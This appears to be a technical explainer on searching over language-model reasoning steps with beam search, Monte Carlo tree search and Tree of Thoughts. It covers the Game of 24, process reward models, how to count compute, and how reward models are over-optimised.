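# Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search over reasoning steps in language models

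## Searching over partial chains of reasoning

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search are methods for exploring a tree of possibilities that is too large to visit in full. Beam search comes from speech recognition in the 1970s, and Monte Carlo tree search comes from computer Go in the 2000s. Researchers now apply them to the reasoning that a language model writes before answering. The model writes several beginnings of a solution, an evaluator scores them, and the model continues only those that look promising. A simpler way to use extra computation on a hard question is to have the model write one longer solution, or write many solutions separately and choose among them at the end.

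### Why one early error can spoil a chain

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and the text so far. The software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A chain of thought is the reasoning that the model writes out this way before it answers.

Writing out intermediate steps helps a language model because later tokens can build on earlier results. But a wrong result also feeds into every later token, and ordinary generation never deletes earlier tokens. The model can write that it has made a mistake and start again. Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains before answering, often do this, but not reliably.

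*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much early errors lower accuracy on competition mathematics. The researchers took a correct write-up that a model had produced, cut the sentences that gave the answer away, and put the rest at the start of a fresh chain. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 94.8% of the problems from the intact text and 28.5% from the altered one. The test is artificial, since the planted text nearly gives the solution. But accuracy was also lower after the models' own errors. When the first step implied a wrong answer, final accuracy was 40% lower on average, and the drop appeared on both easy and hard questions. Stronger models may recover better. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the best model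 tested, lost no accuracy on 53 problems that began from a flawed first step.

To find where errors start, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, had Gemini 3 Pro label every paragraph in the chains of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and people checked the labels. Over 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the chain. Chain length probably explains part of this figure, because failed chains continue long after the error, which moves the error's relative position towards the start. For search, it matters more that over 20% of the failed chains were recoverable, meaning that at least one new continuation sampled from the last valid paragraph reached the correct answer.

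The text after an error can look sensible. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) reports on 20 chains in which DeepSeek-R1 wrongly concluded that a large graph contained no path between two points. In 15 of them, the model left out a connection it had listed earlier, then explored the wrong branch consistently to the end.

### Longer chains, more chains and selective expansion

Sequential compute is compute used to generate a longer chain, in which later tokens depend on earlier ones. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a model use more of it by suppressing the end marker whenever the model was about to stop reasoning and appending the word "Wait". Accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 50% to 57% (two more problems) and then levelled off. Suppressing the marker too often sent the model into repetitive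 loops. When the researchers instead prompted for up to 512 steps, the model exceeded its context window (the maximum length of text it can process) on 12 of the 30 problems.

Parallel compute is compute spent on more candidates, which a machine can generate at the same time. In the simplest form, the model writes N complete chains independently. Majority voting returns the most common final answer, while best-of-N returns the chain that an evaluator scores highest. Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of the N answers is correct, and no rule that picks one of those answers can score higher. If each chain is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.2 and eight chains, that is 83%. Majority voting may not improve with more chains. If one particular wrong answer turns up 30% of the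 time in this example, adding chains makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

Final accuracy is therefore coverage multiplied by the rate at which the selection rule finds a correct candidate when there is one. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both factors. Given three attempts at each of 60 mathematics problems, Qwen3-Next-80B produced a correct answer for 38, but chose a correct one for only 30 when it judged its own attempts. GLM-5 wrote a correct program for 88 of 100 programming tasks but submitted one for only 55, mostly because the judging stage failed to return a usable choice. Choosing among the same programs by running them on each task's example tests raised the 55 to 87.

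Stronger models also leave plenty of room for better selection. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks, pass@5 exceeds single-attempt accuracy by 13.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and by 20.9 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Independent sampling also generates every chain to the end, even those that went wrong in the first paragraph, which selective expansion tries to avoid. Liao and colleagues tested nearly the simplest version. Their model wrote 64 openings of 512 tokens each, a process reward model (PRM, a model trained to score each step of a solution) scored them, and the model completed only the best 16. On average across four benchmarks, a majority vote over those 16 matched a vote over 64 full chains while using less than 30% of the tokens. The best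 average accuracy gain among four models was only 1.1 points.

### The expand-and-select loop

Pruning once, after the opening, is a single round of a more general procedure. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, write it as

F(t+1) = S( ∪ E(s) for all s in F(t) )

Here F(t) is the set of partial chains kept after round t. The expansion function E takes one partial chain s and returns several copies of it, each with a different next step added. The union ∪ pools the results from all the kept chains, and the selection function S keeps some of the pool. After the last round, a final rule, such as taking the highest score or a vote, picks the answer.

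In an invented example, the question is how long a train was moving if it left at 09:40, arrived at 13:15 and stood still for 25 minutes on the way. E writes three steps in the first round and two per live chain in the second, and S keeps the two highest-scoring chains.

| Round | Partial chain | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 09:40 to 13:15 is 3 h 35 min | 0.7 | yes |
| 1 | B: 09:40 to 13:15 is 4 h 35 min | 0.8 | yes |
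| 1 | C: 09:40 to 13:00 is 3 h 20 min | 0.5 | no |
| 2 | A, then subtract the stop: 3 h 10 min | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | A, then add the stop: 4 h | 0.2 | no |
| 2 | B, then subtract the stop: 4 h 10 min | 0.4 | yes |
| 2 | B, then add the stop: 5 h | 0.1 | no |

The search returns the correct answer, 3 hours 10 minutes, even though the evaluator gave its highest first-round score to B, which contains an arithmetic slip. If S had kept only one chain, it would have kept B, and both of B's continuations would have been wrong. Chain C contained no errors and needed only one more addition to be as useful as A, but the search dropped it, and this loop never returns to a dropped chain.

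Best-of-N fits the same scheme. It is the case where a "step" is an entire solution and S runs once.

### What distinguishes one search from another

The systems in the following sections differ in what they treat as a step, what evaluates each step, and how they choose which partial chain to extend next.

A step may be a sentence, a line of algebra, a proof tactic, a sub-question or an arbitrary stretch of text. Buvanesh and colleagues, for example, pause their search every 2,048 tokens. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that short steps allow more precise guidance but increase the number of branches and the amount of computation. Steps can also be too short to judge. When Liao and colleagues cut their openings from 512 tokens to 256, accuracy fell, probably because the PRM had too little reasoning to evaluate.

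The evaluator may be the language model itself, a separately trained model, a program that runs tests, or a proof checker. Its mistakes do more harm in search than in best-of-N, because dropping a good partial chain also removes every solution that could have grown from it. More evaluation helps only up to a point. To explain why, Buvanesh and colleagues consider one correct and one incorrect candidate, where p is the probability that the evaluator fails to rank the correct one higher. They split this probability into two terms, p = p² + p(1 − p). The term p(1 − p) is variance, or inconsistency between evaluations, and averaging repeated scores reduces it. The term p² is squared bias, which stays large when the evaluator prefers the wrong candidate every time. In their search experiments, scoring each partial solution three times instead of once added 2 to 6 points of accuracy. But when the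 models selected among 128 complete solutions, accuracy levelled off 14.3 points below coverage on average, however often they repeated the scoring.

The two methods in this report's title differ in how they choose which chain to extend next. Beam search, which goes back to Bruce Lowerre's 1976 thesis on speech recognition, extends a fixed number of partial chains together and discards the rest after each step. The train example is a beam search of width two.

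Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps the whole tree. It repeatedly walks down from the question, favouring branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, and adds new steps at the bottom. It then estimates the value of these steps (the chance that the partial chain can still end correctly) and updates the scores of all their ancestors. The estimate often comes from the outcome of a rollout, in which the model completes the chain. Rémi Coulom introduced the method for Go, where the search must account for an opponent's moves. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* that the version for language models has no opponent and only looks for a good sequence of steps.

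### How to count the cost

The most common measure is the number of generated tokens, which leaves out calls to the evaluator, and search makes far more of these than best-of-N does. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a formula for a beam search that keeps B₁ partial chains and tries B₂ continuations of each every g steps. For a solution of L steps, the model generates B₁ × (g − 1 + B₂) × L/g steps and the evaluator scores B₁ × B₂ × L/g candidates. With L = 12, B₁ = B₂ = 4 and branching at every step, the search needs 192 generated steps and 192 evaluations. Best-of-16 also generates 192 steps but needs only 16 evaluations. Branching every third step reduces the search to 96 generated steps and 64 evaluations.

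How much time the extra evaluations add depends on the evaluator. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), a small model that outputs only a score took 1.66 seconds to judge 32 solutions on one GPU. A verifier that writes out its reasoning, run twice per solution, took 3,423.7 seconds, more than twice as long as generating the solutions.

Waiting time is separate from the amount of computation. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) distinguishes total tokens, which track the amount of computation, from sequential tokens, the length of the longest chain that has to run in order. Sixteen independent chains of 10,000 tokens come to 160,000 total tokens but 10,000 sequential tokens. A beam search of the same size takes longer, because at each selection every chain is paused until the slowest has finished its step and the evaluator has scored them all.

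Search branches that start from the same prefix can reuse computation, as they do in the system of Zhu and colleagues, because the model stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. A branch that splits off late in a long chain then requires little computation beyond that for its own new tokens. The savings depend on the serving software, and *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) warns that the same token budget can lead to different delays, depending on cache reuse and how requests are batched.

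For these reasons, methods that draw the same number of samples may use different amounts of compute. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent solutions beat the same number of solutions written in sequence, where the model could see its earlier attempts. But the models thought much less once they could see an earlier attempt. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell below 2,000 thinking tokens when it wrote up to eight solutions in sequence. Because the sequential runs also used less compute, the result does not settle which approach is better at equal compute.

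The number of answers a system returns is also a poor guide to how much computation it uses. The system in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) submits one program per problem, so its score is a pass@1, but it uses an average of 7.6 million tokens on each problem.

Some researchers correct for differences in computation between methods. Buvanesh and colleagues compared their method with one that needs almost no computation to score chains, and gave that method twice as many starting chains to keep the totals comparable. Others set a common cap on output, but this still leaves spending unequal. Under one such cap, Yang and colleagues paid $0.176 per mathematics problem when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote three answers and judged them, and $0.096 when it revised a single answer. Many earlier results have no correction. Muennighoff and colleagues,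 for instance, plot a tree search by its thinking tokens and note that the count omits the reward model. Yang and colleagues list seven earlier controlled studies that used a model to judge candidates, and only two counted those calls toward the budget.

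## Tree of Thoughts and the Game of 24

Most work on searching over a language model's reasoning steps goes back to *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023). In this method, the same language model proposes and judges the steps. The method raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, from 4% to 74%. The puzzle suits search unusually well, and the gains on other tasks have been smaller.

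### The puzzle as a tree

The player gets four numbers and has to make 24 from them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. Each step replaces two of the numbers with the result of combining them. Every solution therefore has three steps, and to continue a partial solution the player only needs to know which numbers are left.

For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. The table shows this path and a few of its neighbours.

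| Level | Step | Numbers left | Can still reach 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 4, 9, 10, 13 | yes |
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | yes |
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | yes |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | no |
| 2 | from 4, 4, 10: 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | yes |
| 2 | from 4, 4, 10: 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | no |
| 2 | from 6, 9, 13: 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | yes |
| 3 | from 4, 6: 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | solved |

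A player who starts with 4 + 9 can no longer reach 24, and a model that writes a single chain can make this mistake within its first few tokens. About 60% of GPT-4's chains of thought had failed by the end of the first step.

### Proposing, labelling and keeping steps

The search uses two main prompts. With the first, GPT-4 receives the remaining numbers and proposes possible next steps. With the second, it judges whether the numbers left after each step can still reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Examples in this prompt guide it to try a few combinations and to reject numbers that are plainly too small or too large. Given 4, 4 and 10, it may find (10 − 4) × 4 and answer "sure". Given 8 and 10, it can try every operation and answer "impossible".

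GPT-4 labels each candidate three times. The search keeps the b candidates with the best labels and moves to the next level. This is a beam search of width b, though Yao and colleagues call it breadth-first search.

Tree of Thoughts also tests a depth-first variant on 5 × 5 crosswords, where each step fills in one word and a solution can take ten steps. The search tries the most promising candidate first. If the model rates any remaining clue as impossible to fill, the search abandons that branch, returns to the parent and tries the next candidate. The full method got 60% of the words right, compared with 20% without backtracking.

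### Results on 100 hard puzzles

The puzzles came from a website that ranks 1,362 of them by how long people take to solve each one. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the ones ranked 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Self-consistency (majority vote over 100 chains) | 9% |
| At least one correct chain among 100 | 49% |
| Tree search, width 1 | 45% |
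| Tree search, width 5 | 74% |

The 49% is a fairer baseline for the tree search than the 4% or the 9%, because anyone can check a finished expression with a calculator, so a user who samples 100 chains can pick out a correct one whenever it exists. Voting doesn't use this check, and correct expressions are usually too rare to win the vote. The tree search at width 5 cost $0.74 per puzzle at 2023 prices, compared with $0.47 for the 100 chains. The difference would pay for another 57 chains, but those would be unlikely to close a gap of 25 points.

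At width 1, the search keeps a single partial chain, as ordinary generation does, but compares several candidates before choosing each step. This comparison alone accounts for more than half of the improvement over a single chain of thought.

The 74% may depend on details of the set-up. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites another group's run of Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4 that solved 41% of 100 randomly chosen puzzles. Other methods have since done better with less searching. *Reason from Future* (2025) lists Tree of Thoughts as visiting about 61 states per puzzle, and Cumulative Reasoning, a later method, as visiting 13.7 and solving 94% of puzzles. In *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Mistral-7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, solved all 95 puzzles. That system works forwards from the given numbers and backwards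 from 24, and a program matches the two ends without calling the model. In the same comparison, Forest of Thought, an earlier tree search, reached 93.7%, and another tree search that adds a trained value network reached 85.4%.

### Why the puzzle suits search

The Game of 24 has a small search tree. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, count at most 48 possible first steps, 24 second steps and 8 third steps, which makes 9,216 sequences. A short program can try them all, and Chen and colleagues used one to generate every solution. A language model needs far more computation to solve the puzzle, so the puzzle is useful as a test of the search method.

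Good steps are also rare enough for selection to matter. In the same experiments, fewer than a quarter of the steps that Llama models proposed at the first two levels could still lead to 24. A simple model shows how much a search can save. Suppose that a solution needs n correct steps in a row, that the language model writes a correct next step with probability p, and that any wrong step makes the chain fail. An independent chain then succeeds with probability pⁿ, so it takes 1/pⁿ chains on average to get a correct one. A search that recognises each wrong step at once and retries from the last good position needs only n/p steps on average. With n = 3 and p = 0.1, that is 30 steps instead of 1,000 chains.

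Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, use this example with p = ½ to show that backtracking can save an exponential amount of work. They also prove that a search needs very little backtracking if it has the exact average number of steps remaining from each position. It can then keep a single position and retry from there until it finds a better one. Real evaluators give only rough estimates, so in their experiments the search could return to any earlier position, favoring those GPT-4 rated highly. On the same 100 puzzles, this solved 81% with 15,300 tokens per puzzle, against 74% and 19,200 tokens for Tree of Thoughts. The 81% counts a puzzle as solved if either of two runs solved it, and a difference of seven puzzles in 100 could be chance.

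The calculation assumes that the evaluator recognises dead ends, which is easy when only two numbers are left but harder earlier on. *ARBOR* (2026), which studies errors in long chains of thought, includes the solution 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24. After the first step, the numbers left are 8/3, 3 and 8, and a model could easily dismiss them because of the fraction.

### Can a model judge its own steps elsewhere?

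The crosswords already showed the limits of self-evaluation, as GPT-4 did not recognise some rare words and mistook the correct entry "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling. When Yao and colleagues switched off pruning, the search got fewer words right overall but reached the full solution of three puzzles that the pruned search had missed. Asking GPT-4 three times would probably not have helped with "agend", because repetition does not remove an evaluator's bias.

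Judging steps may still matter less than proposing them. Yao and colleagues split the two roles between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 in the Game of 24. The search solved 64% of the puzzles when GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 judged them, but only 31% with the roles reversed.

Chen and colleagues found something similar with open models. A search of width 5 can return five answers per puzzle, so they scored the average share that were correct. When Llama 3 70B proposed the steps, the success rate was 33.8% with the same model as judge and 33.4% with the 8B version as judge. When the 8B model proposed them, the success rate stayed below 2% with every judge, lower than the 2.3% it achieved by answering directly.

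Chen and colleagues recommend a large model for proposing and a small one for judging, but their results suggest that the judge can be too small. With a 2-billion-parameter judge, the 70B model's success rate fell to 10.8%, about the same as the 10.4% it achieved with plain chain of thought. They also tested a simulated judge whose accuracy they could set, and success kept rising as accuracy increased. A more accurate judge could therefore still improve results, even though the 8B and 70B judges performed similarly.

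The second task was a logic puzzle in which each of three characters either always lies or always tells the truth. Tree search raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 40.4% to 52.0%, a much smaller relative gain than on the Game of 24. The puzzle has only eight possible answers, so a single chain already has a reasonable chance of finding the right one.

Self-evaluated search can be less accurate than a simple vote on questions in ordinary language. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated facts, such as whether the ship that recovered Apollo 13 was named after a Second World War battle. *MITS* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on it. For three of them, Tree of Thoughts was less accurate than a majority vote over 32 reasoning chains. With Qwen2.5-3B, Tree of Thoughts scored 49.9% and the vote scored 56.1%. On two other question sets, Tree of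 Thoughts did better than the vote in most cases, usually by a few points.

### Scoring steps without asking the model

Li and colleagues propose to stop asking the model for a verdict and to use the probabilities that it assigns to text. Their score is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the question q and a partial chain S:

PMI(q; S) = log [ p(S | q) / p(S) ]

Here p(S | q) is the probability the model assigns to the chain with the question in its context, and p(S) is the probability without it. The score is high for text that the question makes much more likely. A step with probability 0.20 with the question and 0.02 without it adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the score. A stock phrase with probabilities 0.30 and 0.25 adds only about 0.18, although the model is more likely to write it.

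The score is a sum over steps, so the search can update it as the chain grows:

PMIₙ₊₁ = PMIₙ + log p(sₙ₊₁ | q, s₁, …, sₙ) − log p(sₙ₊₁ | s₁, …, sₙ)

Most steps raise the total score, which would favour long chains, so Li and colleagues divide it by the number of steps. Their method, MITS, runs a beam search of width 32 on this score and samples more candidates where the model is uncertain about the next step. It then picks the answer by a vote among the top chains, weighted by their scores.

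With Qwen2.5-3B on StrategyQA, MITS reached 68.5%, compared with 65.3% for rStar, the best of the competing tree searches. rStar relies on rollouts and took 816 seconds per question, while MITS took 64. But the majority vote took under 3 seconds, and Li and colleagues did not test it with 20 times as many chains.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from pruning. A version of MITS that expanded the whole tree was more accurate than the pruned version in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Pruning saves computation here, but the accuracy seems to come mainly from the PMI score and the final vote. On StrategyQA, accuracy was 63.3% when the system returned the highest-scoring chain instead of voting.

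PMI measures how closely a chain is tied to the question, but a wrong step can be closely tied to it too. Li and colleagues did not test the Game of 24, where PMI would probably be a poor guide because every legal first step, including 4 + 9 = 13, uses the puzzle's own numbers.

### Larger and smaller budgets

In the Game of 24, three rounds always produce a finished chain, so the amount of computation depends mostly on the width. For problems with no fixed number of steps, *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compares how two descendants of Tree of Thoughts behave with smaller and larger budgets. DPTS is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. SSDP merges sibling branches whose steps have similar meanings, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the text). It aims to avoid exploring the same idea twice, as a search does when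 it reaches 4 and 6 by two routes in the table above.

The researchers ran both methods with Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on 500 competition problems (Math500) and 1,319 school-level word problems (GSM8K). They allowed 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 or 10,000 generated tokens per problem and recorded how often the search produced any finished answer, right or wrong.

| Problems and model | Method | Any answer at 3,000 tokens | Any answer at 10,000 tokens |
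|---|---|---|---|
| Math500, 3B | DPTS | 29.4% | 71.2% |
| Math500, 3B | SSDP | 68.8% | 81.8% |
| Math500, 8B | DPTS | 26.0% | 68.8% |
| Math500, 8B | SSDP | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K, 3B | DPTS | 50.0% | 69.7% |
| GSM8K, 3B | SSDP | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| GSM8K, 8B | DPTS | 67.4% | 99.2% |
| GSM8K, 8B | SSDP | 94.2% | 93.6% |

DPTS needs many samples before its value estimates are informative, and on a small budget it often runs out of tokens before it completes a single chain. But its accuracy on Math500 with the 3B model rose from 23.4% at the smallest budget to 45.5% at the largest.

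SSDP finds an answer sooner but then runs out of branches, because it permanently discards the unexplored part of any branch it merges. It used about 2,000 tokens per problem on average, whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000. The worst case was GSM8K with the 3B model, where, at the smallest budget, 1,308 of 1,319 searches stopped because nothing remained to expand. Accuracy was about 24%, compared with 57% for the 8B model.

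Mahila and colleagues think that the smaller model's embeddings lie closer together, so that a similarity threshold of 0.75 merges distinct steps. They kept each method's published settings and did not try other thresholds, so this explanation is untested, and a stricter threshold might remove much of the problem. They also did not run independent chains at the same budgets, so the results show how the two searches respond to more tokens, but not whether either is worth using on these problems.

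### The puzzle without search

Newer models solve many of these puzzles in a single chain of thought. *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) tested three reasoning models on 50 puzzles without letting them use code. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76%, OpenAI's o3 54% and DeepSeek-R1 47%. On the harder half, they solved 65%, 22% and 32%. The most common mistake was calling a solvable puzzle impossible. Giving the models 25 puzzles at a time probably lowered their scores, because a model that had called one puzzle impossible was more likely to say the same of later ones.

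Lagzian, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *MIRAGE*, report 99.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on a different collection of puzzles. Their system first chooses a way to frame the problem, such as algebraically, and tries another only if the model is not confident in its answer. It used an average of 1.13 framings per puzzle and no tree search. The two results are hard to compare because the puzzles and prompts differ, but both are far above GPT-4's 4%, and the models involved are now more than a year old. Later models can do well on this puzzle without the external search that GPT-4 needed in 2023.

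## Beam search guided by a step-scoring model on competition mathematics

In the Game of 24, GPT-4 could judge a step by trying out the few numbers that were left. A partial solution to a competition problem is harder to judge, so researchers usually use a process reward model (PRM) to score the steps. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, the best-known study of this approach, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that beam search works well with a small compute budget but can do worse than best-of-N with a large one. Later work has mostly attributed the weaker results on large budgets to errors in the PRM.

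### Training a PRM without human labels

Early PRMs were trained on solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, which is expensive for difficult mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced these human labels with labels computed from rollouts. A language model writes solutions to problems with known answers. A second model, the completer, takes the solution up to a given step and finishes it eight times, and a program compares the eight answers with the known one. The "hard" label for the step is 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 otherwise. The "soft" label is the share of right answers, so two right answers out of eight give a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.25.

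The PRM learns to predict these labels. For a step with label y and predicted score r, the training loss is

−[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

The average loss over similar steps is lowest when r equals their average label. A PRM trained on soft labels therefore learns to estimate a step's value, the chance that the completer would reach the right answer from that step.

A step's label does not always match whether the step is correct. A correct step gets a label of 0 if the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. A wrong step can get a high label if the completer repairs the error or reaches the answer by luck. For example, if each completion from a wrong step has a 10% chance of ending in the right answer, a step with eight completions has a 57% chance of getting a hard label of 1. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that rollout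 labels can be worse than labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. Filtering the labels by consensus, for example by keeping only those on which rollouts and a judge agree, makes them more reliable.

Wang and colleagues used their PRM to pick from 256 finished solutions, without any search. On 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, this method beat majority voting by 1.6 to 5.1 points, depending on the model that generated the solutions.

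Snell and colleagues first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, a public set of human labels for GPT-4 solutions. This PRM was easy to exploit, and even best-of-N found wrong solutions with high scores. They suspect this was because solutions from the model they used, Google's PaLM 2-S*, differed too much from GPT-4's. They therefore used PaLM 2-S* rollouts to create soft labels, sampling 16 solutions per training question and 16 rollouts from every step. For 12,000 questions, assuming ten steps per solution, this requires about 31 million rollouts.

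### The algorithm with N = 16 and M = 4

The beam search has two settings, the number of candidates N and the number of continuations M:

1. The model samples N first steps.
2. The PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best N/M.
3. The model samples M next steps for each chain that remains, which brings the number of candidates back to N.
4. The search repeats steps 2 and 3 until the solutions are finished, for at most 40 rounds.

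With N = 16 and M = 4, the model writes 16 first steps and the search keeps four. The model then writes four second steps for each of these, and the search keeps the best four of the resulting 16 chains. All four may share the same first step. The search generates as many steps as best-of-16 but calls the PRM after every one of them. (Snell and colleagues call M the beam width, although the number of chains kept is N/M.)

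To choose among the finished solutions, the search adds up the scores of those that give the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Three solutions that share an answer and score 0.5 each therefore beat a single solution that scores 0.9. The best-of-N baseline uses the same rule. A solution's score is the PRM's score for its last step, which worked better than the lowest step score or the product of all the step scores.

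In one printed example, the problem is to find how many daps equal 42 baps, if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The first step correctly finds that 1 dap is 1.75 yaps, but its PRM score is only 0.21. The score reaches 0.60 when the chain converts 42 baps to 70 yaps, and 0.87 at the correct answer, 40 daps. In another example, a correct solution to a coordinate problem scores between 0.01 and 0.03 for several steps and ends at 0.39. These low scores may be accurate, since they estimate how often PaLM 2-S* would reach the correct answer from each step. The search only needs better candidates to score higher than the others in the same round.

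### Lookahead search

Early scores might be more informative if they reflected where a step leads. In lookahead search, the model extends each candidate by up to k further steps, always choosing the most probable token. The PRM scores the end of this extension, and the search uses that score for the original step. In the daps example, looking three steps ahead along the same chain would have raised the first score from 0.21 to 0.60.

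Because the extensions also use computation, Snell and colleagues count a lookahead search as N(k + 1) sampled solutions. A search with 16 candidates and k = 3 therefore counts as 64, the same as a beam search with N = 64. They consider lookahead search a form of Monte Carlo tree search without random exploration, which they think is of little use once the PRM has been trained.

### Results at different budgets and difficulties

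Snell and colleagues tested on the same 500 MATH problems. To measure difficulty, they sampled 2,048 solutions per problem and sorted the problems into five groups of 100 by PaLM 2-S*'s success rate. They compared the methods at budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. They tried beam search with M = 4 and M = √N, and lookahead search with k = 1 and k = 3.

At small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it was often less accurate than best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget.

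The averages don't show how much the results varied with problem difficulty. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, but best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest group, no method made much progress, probably because the model rarely wrote a good step for the PRM to select.

This suggests choosing the method by difficulty. With the best setting for each difficulty group, 16 solutions per problem gave nearly the accuracy of best-of-64. Snell and colleagues chose the settings on one half of the problems and tested them on the other, which guards against overfitting. But they did not count the computation needed to estimate a problem's difficulty, which took 2,048 samples, eight times the largest search budget. A user could therefore get the fourfold saving only by predicting difficulty with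 much less computation, and the study did not provide a way to do that.

### Over-optimisation

Beam search got worse on easy problems because it found chains that the PRM overrated. Some solutions had only one or two steps, and others ended in repetition. In the example, the chain reaches 40 daps and then continues with several statements that the solution is complete. Most of these empty steps score about 0.9. Lookahead search optimises the PRM's score most strongly, which may be why it did worst.

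A larger budget makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose one candidate in 100 is wrong but scores higher than any correct one. A pool of four contains such a candidate 4% of the time, and a pool of 256 contains one 92% of the time. Best-of-N has the same problem, but the overrated candidate is only one of 256 when the scores are added up. Beam search generates M continuations of it in every round, so its descendants can fill the pool and leave the final vote among solutions that share its mistake.

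*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this overestimation. Researchers are still looking for remedies. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), for instance, tries to improve the PRM without changing the search procedure.

### Revisions, parallel samples and larger models

In a separate experiment, Snell and colleagues tested how to divide a budget between sequential and parallel compute, using whole answers and no step-level search. They trained PaLM 2-S* to revise its work on examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a correct one. They usually chose a last wrong answer similar to the correct one, so that the model would learn to fix mistakes rather than start again.

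The trained model can write a long series of revisions, each based on the four most recent answers. Its success rate rose gradually over the series, even beyond the four revisions it had seen in training. But it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so the system chooses from all the answers in the series instead of always returning the last one.

With a limit of 128 answers, a model can make 128 independent attempts, one series of 128 revisions, or a mixture such as 16 series of eight answers each. On easy problems, a single series was best, presumably because the first attempt was usually close to correct. On harder problems, a mixture did better, since separate attempts can start from different ideas. Choosing the ratio by difficulty, with 64 answers, did better than best-of-256, though this again leaves out the computation used to estimate difficulty.

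The PRM from the search experiments worked poorly on the revised answers, although both came from versions of PaLM 2-S*, so Snell and colleagues had to train another evaluator for those answers. They did not try combining revisions with tree search.

They also compared extra computation on a small model with a model about 14 times larger that writes a single answer. Training a model with P parameters on T tokens takes about 6PT operations, and generating G tokens takes about 2PG. If a model F times larger has the same total cost as the small model with c times its usual generation, then

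c = F + 3(F − 1) × T/G

When a model generates 0.16 tokens for every training token over its lifetime, the small model can use about 258 times its usual computation on each question. At 22 tokens for every training token, the factor falls to about 16. The small model usually did better on easy and medium problems when total use was low. The larger model was usually better on hard problems or under heavy use.

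### Keeping the search trees separate

Beam search looked even better with small open models. In Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024), Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Sasha Rush ran the same algorithm with Llama 3.2 1B. Beam search with N = 4 was as accurate as best-of-16, and with N = 16 it was as accurate as best-of-256. With N = 32, the 1B model matched the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. These comparisons count only generated solutions, not the PRM's additional computation.

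Here, too, beam search did worse than best-of-N on easy problems, especially at large budgets, and sometimes worse than majority voting. On medium and hard problems, it gave consistent gains. In the search trees, variety was lost when the PRM gave one step a very high score and that step's descendants took over the whole search.

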